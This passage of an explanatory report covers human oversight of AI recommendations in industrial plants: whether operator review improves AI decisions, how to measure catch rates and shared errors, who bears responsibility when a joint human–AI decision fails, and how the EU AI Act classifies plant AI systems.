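The last two rows probably matter most for a plant. One of the experiments used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and people with the AI scored 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone scored 81% and people with the AI scored 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Plant owners tend to buy an AI for the decisions it makes better than their operators do, and if this hypothesis is right, those are the decisions where a human check is most likely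 to make the result worse.

In more than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, the AI gave its input and a person made the final choice, as under an approval scheme. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance, and their average effect of +0.22 could easily be due to chance. Results varied greatly between experiments, so none of these averages predicts the result in a particular control room. The average benefit of +0.64 over unaided people may be too high, because statistical tests found signs that studies showing such a benefit were more likely to be published. The tests found no such signs for the comparison with the better party.

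### What later work has added

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. By 26 October 2026 they had 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. People working with AI again did better than people alone (+0.53), but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (−0.35, from the 171 effect sizes that allowed the comparison). Because the same pattern appeared in new studies of much newer AI, it is less likely to be specific to older models.

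Explanations had made no significant difference in 2024, but were now associated with larger gains over the unaided person. Pairs that divided the work did better on both comparisons. These associations come from very different experiments, and the agents may have misread some papers, since the researchers checked only 30 by hand at each stage. The researchers also excluded simple predictive models, so a study of the bearing-life model in the compressor example would not have qualified.

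Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) pose a more serious challenge to the pessimistic result in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They re-examined the 74 studies from 2024 to see what participants had a chance to learn. The typical study was a single session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on whether participants had been right. Only ten studies had any conditions with feedback. Average synergy was +0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. With explanations, the gap was wider, at +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so something else about those ten may explain the difference.

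If feedback turns out to be the cause, process optimisation and maintenance planning should differ. The column operator soon sees results from which she can learn when to trust the AI. The planner could go for years without learning this, because his overhauls destroy much of the evidence of whether the predictions were right.

### From hotel reviews to a distillation column

Laboratory tasks differ from plant decisions in ways that could make complementarity either easier or harder to achieve in a plant. Someone judging a hotel review usually has only the text the AI has, whereas an operator may have spoken to the pump crew, which should make complementarity easier. But people get far fewer reminders to check an AI that is wrong 2% of the time than one that is wrong 27% of the time. Many laboratory participants were also crowdworkers or students, with nothing like an operator's training.

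The scoring also differs, because most of the experiments used overall accuracy, which treats every error alike. Vaccaro and colleagues note that keeping a person in the process may be worthwhile even when the AI is more accurate on average, if that person prevents rare but very expensive errors. An average score would not show that benefit, so a plant has to measure it directly.

Medicine gives some idea of the opposite risk, that people abandon correct decisions because of the AI's advice. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, reports that in controlled studies of decision support, clinicians changed a right answer to a wrong one in 6–11% of cases after seeing the computer's advice. In one large randomised study, accurate AI raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while a systematically biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points. With explanations added,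 the biased AI still lowered accuracy by 9.1 points.

### Measures to use instead

A plant needs to know what share of the AI's wrong outputs the operator catches (c) and what share of its right ones she rejects (f). If the AI is wrong with probability p, the pair's error rate is

p × (1 − c) + (1 − p) × f

For the day operator, this is 0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.0061, or 2.2%. Her review reduces mistakes only if p × c is greater than (1 − p) × f. At a 2% error rate, c has to be more than 49 times f. If the supplier cuts the AI's error rate to 0.5%, c has to be more than 199 times f, so a more accurate AI is harder for a person to improve on. The deferral rule also depends on these figures, because they determine how often a decision is still wrong after review.

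Counting mistakes is also flawed because it gives a spoiled batch and a missed saving the same weight. If a wrong change costs 20,000 euros and rejecting a good change loses 200 euros in savings, the day operator's four catches save 80,000 euros and her six unnecessary refusals cost 1,200. Her reviews therefore save 78,800 euros before counting her time, even though they increase the number of mistakes. But if each of the 1,000 reviews costs 100 euros of her time, the plant loses 21,200 euros overall, whereas it gains 100,000 euros from the night operator's reviews. The day operator would do better to review fewer recommendations and choose them more carefully.

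Catching an error too late doesn't help, so the plant also has to measure time to intervene. Sherry (2025) compares the time an operator takes to complete a procedure with the time the situation allows, and stresses that both vary from one occasion to the next. His measure is the share of runs in which the operator finishes too late, and he treats less than 0.1% as acceptable. An operator who needs 9 minutes on average and has 12 will still be late in about 11.5% of cases if those times have standard deviations of 2 and 1.5 minutes and are independent and normally distributed. Demonstrating a rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs without a single late one, which is possible in a computer model of the operator but hardly with real crews.

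The last measure is the outcome, such as energy use, off-specification product or pump failures, compared with a stated baseline. Company announcements usually compare a plant with its own past. At best, this shows that people with the AI do better than people without it, but not whether the operators still contribute anything. To find that out, engineers can run the AI's original recommendations through a simulator and compare the results with those of what the operators did. If operators also record their own choice on a few decisions before seeing the AI's, the plant can count how often the advice turned a right answer into a wrong one and how often it did the reverse.

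Asking operators how they would behave is no substitute for observing them. Stein describes pilots who had said they would not shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, but did so in the simulator.

### How many errors it takes to measure anything

These measures require someone to know which recommendations were wrong. The refusals are few enough to check one by one, but the missed errors are scattered among 990 acceptances. An engineer who checks 100 of the day operator's acceptances at random will find, on average, between one and two of her 16 missed errors, and has nearly a one in five chance of finding none.

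Trainers can avoid this problem by planting known errors in old cases that operators replay away from the live controls. Each operator still sees few planted errors, so the measured catch rates are imprecise. If an operator catches 4 of 20, her measured rate is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 6% to 44%. Even the gap between the day operator's 4 and the night operator's 10 out of 20 could be luck, since two equally good operators would differ by at least that much about one time in ten.

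Narrowing the interval to about five points either side of 20% takes around 250 planted errors. If each shift includes one replayed case with wrong advice, a plant with two shifts a day would need four months to measure the crew as a whole. Measuring one of five operators who share the shifts would take about 20 months, and by then the supplier will probably have replaced the model. It therefore makes sense to measure crews rather than individuals. The result will still tend to overstate how well crews perform, because people look harder when they know that a case is a test. It will also depend on which errors are planted, as a crew that spots an absurd setpoint may still miss a plausible one.

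Small numbers also make it hard for operators to notice that an AI has got worse. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (2026) analyses an experiment in which 60 people used an aid that was initially 75% or 90% reliable. Its reliability then stayed the same or fell by 5% or 10% without warning. The paper aims to find how large the drop must be before half of the users report it. An AI that goes from 2% wrong to 4% wrong has doubled its errors, but this is a smaller drop in reliability than those tested. Over 100 recommendations, an operator who caught every error would see about four instead of two, and an AI that hadn't changed would produce four or more about one time in seven. Software that tallies errors over thousands of recommendations is more likely to detect the decline than a person is.

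### Errors that the operator and the AI share

Suppose the day operator would be wrong 3% of the time if she decided alone, and the AI is wrong 2% of the time. She let through 16 wrong recommendations per thousand, about 27 times the 0.6 per thousand (3% × 2%) expected if their errors were independent.

Multiplying the two rates is valid only if the AI's errors tell you nothing about hers. The correct calculation is

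P(both wrong) = P(AI wrong) × P(operator misses the error, given that the AI is wrong)

and the last term is 80% for her, not 3%. It doesn't take a strong link to spoil the simple product. If the correlation between their errors is ρ, the chance that both are wrong is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

With error rates of 2% and 3%, a correlation of just 0.1 raises the result from 0.06% to 0.3%, five times as much.

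The most obvious cause of errors shared by the operator and the AI is a drifting thermometer. Some cases are also hard for everyone, such as the first day with a new crude. And since people check a reliable system less, the operator's error rate depends partly on the AI's. If a supplier halves the AI's errors from 20 to 10 per thousand and the night operator stops checking in response, the plant still ends up with 10 mistakes per thousand, as before.

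Adding a second reviewer doesn't justify multiplying probabilities again either. Stein cites an experiment in which teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems the automation had failed to flag, and warns that each reviewer may assume someone else has checked.

Engineers have met this problem before with duplicated equipment. Bui, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Next-Generation Probabilistic Risk Assessment via Advanced Simulation-Informed, Socio-Technical, and AI-Driven Approaches*, work with the emergency diesel generators of nuclear plants, where 1.38% of failures hit both generators in a pair, according to industry data. If each generator fails on one occasion in 100, independent failures would disable both about once in 10,000 occasions. Shared failures would add roughly another 1.4, so even this small share more than doubles the risk of losing both.

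Bui and colleagues also simulated the wear and repair of one oil-pipe coupling on the two generators. The chance of an imperfect repair added more uncertainty about shared failures than any other factor, including the properties of the metal. The same concern applies to an AI that plans maintenance. If it misjudges a duty pump and its standby in the same way, the standby no longer provides the protection the planner is counting on. Bui and colleagues have a separate project on AI-driven maintenance, but their generator figures come from equipment records and simulation. No comparable database exists for errors that operators and AI systems make together.

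### Reliability models for the pair

The difference between the two kinds of calculation shows up clearly in Wen (2023), in *The Digital Divide in Process Safety*, a risk analysis of a vessel that separates gas from liquid under pressure. Wen first uses layer of protection analysis, a standard method in the process industries, which multiplies the failure probabilities of successive safeguards:

| Safeguard | Chance that it fails |
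|---|---|
| Basic control system | 1 in 100 |
| Operator's response to an alarm | 1 in 10 |
| Safety instrumented system | 1 in 100 |
| Manual shutdown | 1 in 100 |

The product is one in ten million. Wen then builds a Bayesian network, a model in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. It includes causes such as sensor faults, network failures, fatigue and time pressure. The network gives an accident probability of 7.6 to 110 in a million, which is 76 to 1,100 times the product.

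Shared causes explain only part of that difference, because the network also uses more pessimistic inputs, such as a 10–20% chance of sensor failure. Some of its numbers are expert judgements, and Wen accepts that such ranges are suitable only for comparing designs. Most of what he calls AI is ordinary control and safety equipment, and he leaves controllers based on machine learning for later work. The analysis is weak evidence about the risk of any real plant with an AI, but a useful warning about the method.

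The weakest assumption in multiplying the failure probabilities is that the four safeguards fail independently. Two of them are human actions, quite possibly by the same person, and an operator who has misunderstood an alarm is likely to misjudge the need for a shutdown too. If the manual shutdown fails half the time in those cases instead of once in a hundred, the risk rises 50-fold, to five in a million.

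Specialists in human reliability call this dependency, which the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, defines as the effect of one human action's success or failure on the actions that follow. *Human Error Dependency Treatment in Human Reliability Analysis* (Cheng and Mosleh, 2025) reports that early methods simply multiplied the error probability by a correction factor, and that researchers have still not studied the shared organisational and design causes enough. *Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis* (Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh, 2026) singles out recovery from accidents, where operators must carry out several actions in sequence under growing stress. An AI that advises on all of those actions would be another factor they share.

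Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues (2025), in *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors*, list the ways a transfer of control between a person and AI can go wrong. For instance, the AI may request a takeover too late, or the person may take over before understanding the state of the reactor. The paper assumes that AI is suitable for the job in principle and that a person always remains involved, and it leaves calculating probabilities to a later step, "if required". The list can't show that a design is safe enough, but it can help engineers find causes shared by several of these failures, such as a wrong sensor signal or a badly designed display, before they calculate any probabilities.

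Bye asks whether analysts can assess the person and the AI separately or must treat them as one system. He thinks methods that start from the human role may still work, since what matters is what the person has to do, not how the software works inside. That seems right, but the analyst would still need to know how often the operator catches that particular AI's errors, which a general table of human error rates doesn't include.

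Bye also notes that AI developers may be pleased with a system that is right 94% of the time, while nuclear control requires failure rates of around one in a million. If both figures are chances per decision, an operator checking the AI could miss only one in 60,000 of its errors to meet the nuclear standard. Demonstrating that would require the operator to catch about 180,000 planted errors without a miss. Bye suggests basing the safety claim instead on conventional systems that work in parallel with the AI. For the column, those systems would need their own thermometer.

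## Who is responsible for a joint decision

When a planner and an AI make the same mistake, it is hard to say who is responsible, partly because "responsible" has several meanings. After a pump fails, a technician may ask what caused the failure, a manager may ask whose job it was to prevent it, a colleague may ask who deserves the blame, and an accountant may ask who has to pay. Each question may have a different answer.

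The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart drew up the classic list of these senses in the 1960s. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) uses a version with four:

- **Causal responsibility:** someone or something is a cause of what happened.
- **Role responsibility:** someone has tasks or duties that come with a position.
- **Moral responsibility:** someone is the author of what happened, or deserves blame for it.
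- **Legal responsibility:** someone is liable to a legal sanction, such as paying compensation.

An AI system can cause an outcome and can have tasks, but according to *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, it can't have moral or legal duties because it is neither a moral agent nor a legal person. Saying "the AI got it wrong" may therefore correctly identify a cause, but it doesn't settle who had a duty, who deserves blame or who pays.

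Sources disagree somewhat about how the senses of responsibility depend on one another. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* treats causal responsibility as necessary for both moral and legal responsibility. *What's my role?* (2024) points out that people can be vicariously responsible, answering for someone else's act without having contributed to it. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), which is about military teams, cites a declaration that treats responsibility as a relationship, so it also matters to whom someone is responsible. For example, a planner is responsible to the production manager for explaining a pump failure and to the fitter who opens the pump for making the job safe.

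### The pump that failed

In this version of the maintenance example, the pump still has a 15% chance of failing before the shutdown in 30 days, but the database now lists the standby pump. The break-even point is therefore 28.6%, and the AI advises waiting. The planner agrees. On day 19 the pump fails, and the standby takes over. A supplier built the AI model, and an integrator, a firm that fits such systems into plants, connected it to the sensors and the database.

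The causes of the loss include a worn bearing, the AI's recommendation, the planner's approval and the plant owner's decision to buy the system. The planner was responsible for deciding when to do the overhaul, the supplier for providing sound predictions, the integrator for feeding the model the right data, and the plant owner for giving the planner the means to do his job. The plant owner bears the loss, unless a contract or statute moves some of it to another company.

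About one in seven pumps with this prediction can be expected to fail before the shutdown, so the failure alone is not evidence of a bad decision. There may be nobody to blame, although different facts could change that.

**The planner held information that the AI lacked.** Suppose he knew that the standby pump's motor was away for repair, though the database still listed the pump as available. He then bears most of the moral responsibility, because that fact would have reversed the decision and he had plenty of time to use it. The plant owner shares responsibility if nobody had the job of updating the database, and the integrator does if the planner tried to record the missing motor but the software had no field for it. The supplier bears none, because its 15% figure was sound.

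The planner had two minutes per case, and this time he didn't know about the motor. He could have found out with a ten-minute call to the workshop, but calling about all forty of the week's cases would have taken nearly seven hours. It was still his job to decide, but much of the blame shifts to the managers who set the workload.

Some of the blame may stay with the planner. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue that people who work with such systems have a duty to check whether the systems allow them to do what they ought to do. The planner should therefore have told his manager that two minutes was too short. If he did and nothing changed, he bears little blame. Designers also have a duty not to make that check unduly difficult, so the integrator shares the blame if it placed the standby's status three menus deep.

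Suppose the supplier knew that the model had drifted, because it had learned from other customers that pumps given a 15% chance of failure were failing 35% of the time. At 35%, an overhaul is cheaper even with a standby. The planner had no way of knowing this, so if the supplier kept quiet, it bears most of the blame. If the supplier warned the integrator, which never passed the warning on, the integrator bears much of the blame. If the warning reached the plant owner, whose managers kept using the model anyway, they bear most of it. An investigator should find out how far the warning got.

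**Management penalised overrides.** Suppose a field operator had told the planner that the pump sounded rough. The planner wanted to overhaul it, but his last three overrides had reduced his bonus, so he followed the AI's advice to wait and the pump failed. The managers who designed the bonus share the blame, because they penalised him for doing his job properly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count coercive threats among the conditions that excuse people, but a smaller bonus is hardly a threat of that kind. The planner therefore keeps some responsibility, and he would keep more if the failure could have injured somebody. The integrator and supplier share the blame only if they built the report that counts overrides as losses.

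*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) describes a similar problem among soldiers who know their legal duties but haven't developed the capacity to resist pressure from superiors. Reminding the soldiers or the planner of their duties would do little about the pressure.

### Can a decision have nobody to answer for it?

In all four variations, somebody knew something or had a power that could have changed the decision. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that with machines that learn, there may be no such person. His argument runs roughly as follows:

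1. A person is fairly responsible only for what she can control, which means that she knows the relevant facts and can choose between alternatives.
2. An ordinary machine's manual gives its operator that control. If the machine works as specified, the operator answers for the result, and if it doesn't, the manufacturer does.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules during operation and has to make mistakes in order to learn, so its manufacturer can't predict what it will do.
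4. People often can't supervise such a machine, because it has more information than they do or works too fast.
5. Nobody therefore has enough control over some of its actions, and it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible for them.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. Matthias adds that society can't do without learning machines, so morals and law will have to deal with the responsibility gap.

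The third premise is weaker for today's plants than for Matthias's lift. Adelard assumes that AI in nuclear operations will normally finish learning before installation, because showing that every later change in its behaviour is safe would probably be infeasible. Engineers can test a model that no longer changes, but it can still behave unexpectedly because, as Matthias notes, people can only try examples on a neural network and observe the output.

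The fourth premise fits an AI that moves twelve setpoints every few minutes much better than it fits maintenance, where the planner has days to check.

It is also doubtful that unpredictable actions leave no one responsible. People can be responsible for accepting a risk even if they cannot predict when a failure will happen. Matthias dismisses statistical knowledge because a good average does not rule out a particular error, but the planner and the plant owner knowingly accepted a 15% chance of failure and knew roughly what a failure would cost. Matthias himself allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without properly advertising their dangers.

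Other philosophers accept the gap but deny that it matters much. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss Simpson and Müller's comparison of AI to bridges. A bridge sometimes collapses even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and society accepts that nobody is to blame. On this view, people can accept the same of AI if its failures are as rare as technology allows and its risks are fairly shared. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are acceptable, but reply that the argument is circular. Engineers broadly agree on what reasonable care means for a bridge, but have no comparable agreement on how often to check a pump model for drift.

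Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also think Matthias described only one of four responsibility gaps. He described a culpability gap, where nobody deserves blame for a harm. Large bureaucracies produced such gaps long before machines could learn. In a moral accountability gap, people can't explain their own decisions to one another. A public accountability gap leaves citizens without an explanation from public bodies. An active responsibility gap exists when people don't know about their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. If the planner can't say why a pump should wait, the plant has an accountability gap even if the pump runs for another ten years.

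### Blame for the nearest person

The opposite injustice is blaming someone for far more than they controlled. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology's reputation at the expense of the nearest person.

She starts from the fact that automation spreads control among designers, managers, regulators and operators, but rules and public expectations still place responsibility on the person at the controls. After an accident, that person's last actions are easy to see, while the technology is considered sound if it performed to its specification. The operator therefore takes the blame for decisions others made months or years earlier.

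Elish's industrial example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Workers clearing a blocked pipe accidentally cut off the feedwater, and the reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve then stuck open and cooling water drained away. Reserve water couldn't get through because someone had left valves closed after a test two days earlier, and according to Elish, nothing in the control room showed this. The operators also had no direct reading of the cooling-water level. They inferred from another tank that there was too much water and switched off the backup pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

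Within two weeks of the accident, a Los Angeles Times headline read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". The operators had made the accident worse, as Elish accepts, but managers had known about problems with the blocked pipe for weeks and kept the reactor running. They had also told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money.

A narrow test of the technology can also leave the human with the blame. Elish discusses the Air France crash of 2009, in which the autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors. She notes that an autopilot meets its certification standard if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If an accident results from the interaction between pilot and autopilot, then by that standard only the pilot can have failed. A plant owner would repeat this mistake by testing only whether the pump model predicts accurately, and not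 whether planners can use its predictions.

The person closest to an accident doesn't always get the blame. In the 1980s a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the story became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault. Patients' reports of pain were also the technicians' only sign that the machine had malfunctioned. This gives a plant reason not to demand a cause by the next morning's meeting, because the first thing an investigator will find is the planner's name on the approval.

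The person nearest to a failure can also be the right one to blame. A planner who knew about the missing motor and said nothing had plenty of control, so calling him a crumple zone would wrongly excuse him.

Elish's evidence is case histories, mostly of accidents that made headlines, so it shows that misplaced blame happens but not how often. An experiment could measure this by giving people the same account of the failed pump, except that half would read that the planner decided alone and half that he followed an AI's advice. If 65% of the first group and 50% of the second named the planner as mainly to blame, researchers would need about 170 readers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To test for a crumple zone, they would also have to vary how much the planner could have known or done and see whether the blame changed with it.

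### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven try to say what must be true of a system for people to be fairly responsible for what it does. The idea of meaningful human control began in the debate on autonomous weapons, but they intend it for other technology too. Their argument has four steps:

1. People are responsible for an action when the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. They take this from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza.
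2. An AI can be part of the process through which people act.
3. The whole process, including the AI, must therefore respond to the relevant human reasons and to the relevant facts. This is the tracking condition.
4. At least one person who designs or uses the system must be able to understand what it can do, and that others may rightly hold them to account for its effects. This is the tracing condition.

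Engineers can partly test tracking by changing one fact at a time. If they mark the standby pump as unavailable, the advice for a pump with a 15% risk should change from waiting to overhauling it. They should also change facts that ought to make no difference. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background. A pump model could similarly learn to predict low risk for any pump with a recent work order, even if the crew had only painted it.

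Tracing fails if one person understands the system and another feels responsible for it. In their military example, programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. In a plant, the supplier's engineers might know that the model is poor at predicting seal failures but expect the planner to catch them. The planner might expect to answer for every pump but believe that the model predicts seal failures well.

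The two conditions don't require a person to approve every action. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that control can also come from an earlier decision, whereas some critics of autonomous weapons want a human decision just before each attack. A production manager who authorises closed-loop mode could therefore be responsible for setpoint changes that she never sees, but only if she understands where the AI works, how it tends to fail and what it could do to the plant.

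The theory doesn't specify how reliably a system must respond to reasons, or whose reasons count, so the people who apply it have to make these difficult choices. If managers care only about this month's output, an AI that postpones every overhaul may track their reasons very well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this, because they regard meaningful human control as necessary but not sufficient for a good system. Meaningful human control helps to identify who can answer for a decision, which is a separate question from whether the decision was right.

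### Assigning duties before anything fails

A more practical proposal is for the plant owner to list in advance everything that people must do to keep a joint decision sound, and to name a person for each duty, so that someone is always answerable. This has much in its favour. *What's my role?* draws on earlier work that found role responsibility can fail in three ways, when a duty is unassigned, duplicated or not communicated. For example, nobody may have the job of keeping the list of standby pumps correct. The planner and the reliability engineer may both have it, and each assume the other has checked. Or the supplier may expect the plant to report every replaced sensor without having told anyone there.

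The objection is that naming someone as responsible does not give that person control. US aviation rules have for decades made the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, while computers have taken over more of the flying. Elish concludes that responsibility has not been shared out along with control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, so blaming people who lacked these is unfair and hard to enforce in court. A plant owner can write that "the planner is responsible for all AI-assisted decisions" and still give the planner only two minutes per case. The rule then changes who is blamed when a pump fails, without increasing the number of pumps that are checked.

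The objection is convincing about blame but weaker about money. A plant owner can agree to cover the cost of every failed pump, whoever was at fault, because paying for a loss doesn't imply guilt. Employees may also be more willing to describe what happened if they don't expect a bill. Removing blame altogether would go too far, since Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that people who can always avoid it have less incentive to prevent harm. It seems fairest to reserve blame for those who had the knowledge and the means to act, and to check that a person will have both before assigning them a duty.

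### A responsibility table

A useful table of responsibilities is organised by type of decision, because the same operator may choose one setting and only supervise how another is chosen. It also shows what other people must do for the person who decides. The entries below are an example, and a real table would name the people responsible and their deputies.

| Decision | Who decides | What others must provide | Who steps in if that person can't act |
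|---|---|---|---|
| Accept a new setpoint in advisory mode | Operator | Integrator: current readings and the age of the proposal. Plant owner: time to check | Shift supervisor |
| Allow closed-loop mode | Production manager | Supplier: tested range and known weaknesses. Integrator: a disconnect that works | Plant manager |
| Take over from the AI | Operator | Integrator: a list of the AI's recent moves. Plant owner: practice at manual control | Second operator |
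| Overhaul a pump or wait | Planner | Supplier: recent error rates. Plant owner: a correct list of standby pumps | Maintenance manager |
| Install a new model version | Control engineer | Supplier: a list of changes and test results | Engineering manager |

The AI has no row or column because it can carry out tasks but can't have obligations to anyone. The third column matters most when something goes wrong. For example, if the list of standby pumps was out of date, an investigator can see that the plant owner failed to provide something the planner relied on.

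The people named in the table should test it before they sign it. They could each explain what they would have done in an old case, such as the failed pump, and how long it would have taken. If the planner says he would have phoned the workshop, but his schedule allows only two minutes, both the table and the schedule are wrong.

### The decision record

The table says who should do what, and a record shows some of what they did. For the failed pump, it might look like this:

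| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Vibration 4.5 mm/s, standby listed as available, shutdown in 30 days |
| Model version | 3.2 |
| Recommendation | Wait, with a 15% chance of failure before the shutdown |
| What the planner saw | Summary screen and vibration trend, but not the standby's repair history |
| Time allowed | Two minutes, with 40 cases on the list |
| Action | Accepted after 50 seconds |
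| Reason | "Standby available" |

Software can fill in every part of the record except the reason for the decision. If the planner needs 15 seconds to write each reason, 40 cases a week take ten minutes. The record should include a copy of the screen at the time of the decision, because the same screen may show different data a month later.

Such a record can show that the database listed a standby, that the software displayed 15%, and that the planner had little time, but not what he noticed or thought. Fifty seconds may mean that he was careless, or that he had inspected the pump that morning. "Standby available" may be his real reason or just the quickest thing to type. The record also doesn't establish that its inputs were true, and in this case one of them may be false.

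The record would help more in some variations of the case than in others. It would clearly show the two-minute limit. If the planner knew about the missing motor but had not written it down, the record would not show that he knew, though the workshop's messages might. Evidence of what the supplier knew about drift would be in the supplier's own files, so the plant owner needs a contract that gives access to them. The effect of a penalty on overrides would be visible only across many records, for example if the share of overrides fell from 8% to 2% after the new bonus scheme began, though a better model could cause the same fall.

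A single failure is weak evidence about whether the model was sound, because it is only 2.3 times as likely if the true risk is 35% as it is if the risk is 15%. A collection of records is much stronger evidence. If 40 pumps are left running after the model predicts a 15% risk of failure for each, about six should fail. If 14 fail, the model has almost certainly drifted or was wrong from the start, because a sound model would produce that many failures in only about one in 700 such groups.

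If engineers keep the old model version as well as its output, they can repeat the calculation with the standby marked as unavailable. If the advice changes to an overhaul, the wrong database entry explains the bad advice. That still doesn't prove an overhaul would have saved the pump, since the crew might have fitted a faulty bearing.

Knowing that the pump failed also makes the planner's decision look worse than it was. To counter this, a plant owner can mix the record of that decision with nine from similar cases in which the pump kept running, and have reviewers judge all ten without knowing the outcomes. If they don't single out the decision that preceded the failure as poor, the planner probably did nothing unusual.

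Records lose their value if people write them mainly to protect themselves. A planner who has seen a colleague punished for an honest entry will probably write "followed AI recommendation" for every decision. The supplier also has an interest in what the records contain, because they might show that it sold a model that had drifted. The plant owner should therefore keep a separate copy that neither the supplier nor the plant's managers can edit.

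## What law and safety standards require

A plant owner can't freely assign every duty in the responsibility table, because the law already assigns some of them. In the European Union, the best-known law on the subject, the AI Act of 2024, probably imposes few requirements on an AI that reduces a distillation column's steam use. Older rules on contracts and process safety matter more for such a system.

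### Which plant systems are high-risk

Most of the AI Act's duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. The Act calls the company that develops and sells an AI system the provider, and the organisation that uses it the deployer. In a plant, these are normally the supplier and the plant owner.

The European Commission's *Article 6* page gives two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. The first is by having a use listed in Annex III of the Act. According to the Austrian regulator RTR, the list includes safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It can therefore cover a safety system in a power station or gas network, but it does not include chemicals or refining.

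The second route to high-risk status is through product law. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU laws, or a safety component of one, and if an outside body has to assess that product before sale. Those laws cover products such as pressure vessels and equipment for explosive atmospheres.

Both routes depend on what counts as a safety component. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the definition. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A system used only for performance optimisation, automation or convenience does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

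The column's optimiser probably meets none of these criteria, because it works in a chemical plant, its purpose is to save steam, and its worst likely failure is a tank of spoiled product. The law firm DLA Piper similarly says that AI for optimising industrial energy use may not be safety-related if a failure only reduces efficiency, unlike AI that detects dangerous overheating and triggers a shutdown.

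An AI that controls a reactor's cooling is a harder case. Its supplier may have designed it only to save cooling water, but a failure could overheat the reactor. The supplier could argue that the safety instrumented system would shut the reactor down first. Even if that argument fails, the AI would also have to be a component of a regulated product, and it is doubtful whether software added to a plant's control system years later is part of the reactor vessel.

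The definition covers danger to "persons or property", but the exception that brings an optimiser back within it mentions only health and safety. It is therefore unclear how to classify an optimiser whose failure could wreck a compressor without hurting anyone.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* should help classify systems, though the version the Commission opened for comment until 23 July 2026 was a draft. Its examples appear on two Commission pages, *Critical Infrastructure* and *High-risk AI in regulated products*.

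| AI system | Treatment in the draft | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure sensor in a drinking-water network | High-risk | It is a safety component in the supply of water |
| Prediction of runaway pressure that triggers a shutdown | Safety function, so high-risk if an outside body must assess the equipment | Its purpose is to prevent harm |
| Predictive maintenance for a gas pipeline | Not high-risk | Independent safety systems keep working |
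| Forecasts of electricity demand | Not high-risk | Other systems handle the core safety functions |
| Warnings of power cuts for grid operators | Not high-risk | They are one precaution among several |

The infrastructure examples follow the Act's *Recital 55*, which describes infrastructure safety components as systems that "directly protect" the infrastructure, people or property. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls this description a narrow gateway.

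Some of the examples are hard to reconcile. Software that finds anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions such as load distribution or shutdowns, but not if it "enriches" an operator's decisions by finding anomalies for her to check. A supplier could describe the same product either way. Predictive maintenance has the same problem. The pipeline tool is outside the high-risk category, but the page on regulated products counts detecting wear in a part as a safety function if the part's failure could hurt someone. A model that monitors a compressor bearing could meet that description if a broken bearing might release gas.

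According to the legal publisher Mondaq, the draft treats human involvement as irrelevant to the classification because it doesn't change what the system is for, so running the AI in advisory mode does not settle how it is classified. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that "safety component" has its own meaning in the AI Act, independent of other EU product laws, so engineers can't settle the classification from their own standards either.

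A listed system can still fall outside the high-risk class if it does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and poses no significant risk. The supplier must then document its assessment and register the system. A plant owner should ask for this document before buying, since it shows what the supplier assumed about the plant's other protection.

### Duties for suppliers and plant owners

Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists five things overseers must be able to do. The right-hand column below applies them to an AI that predicts runaway pressure in a reactor and shuts the reactor down.

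| Ability | What it could mean at the reactor |
|---|---|
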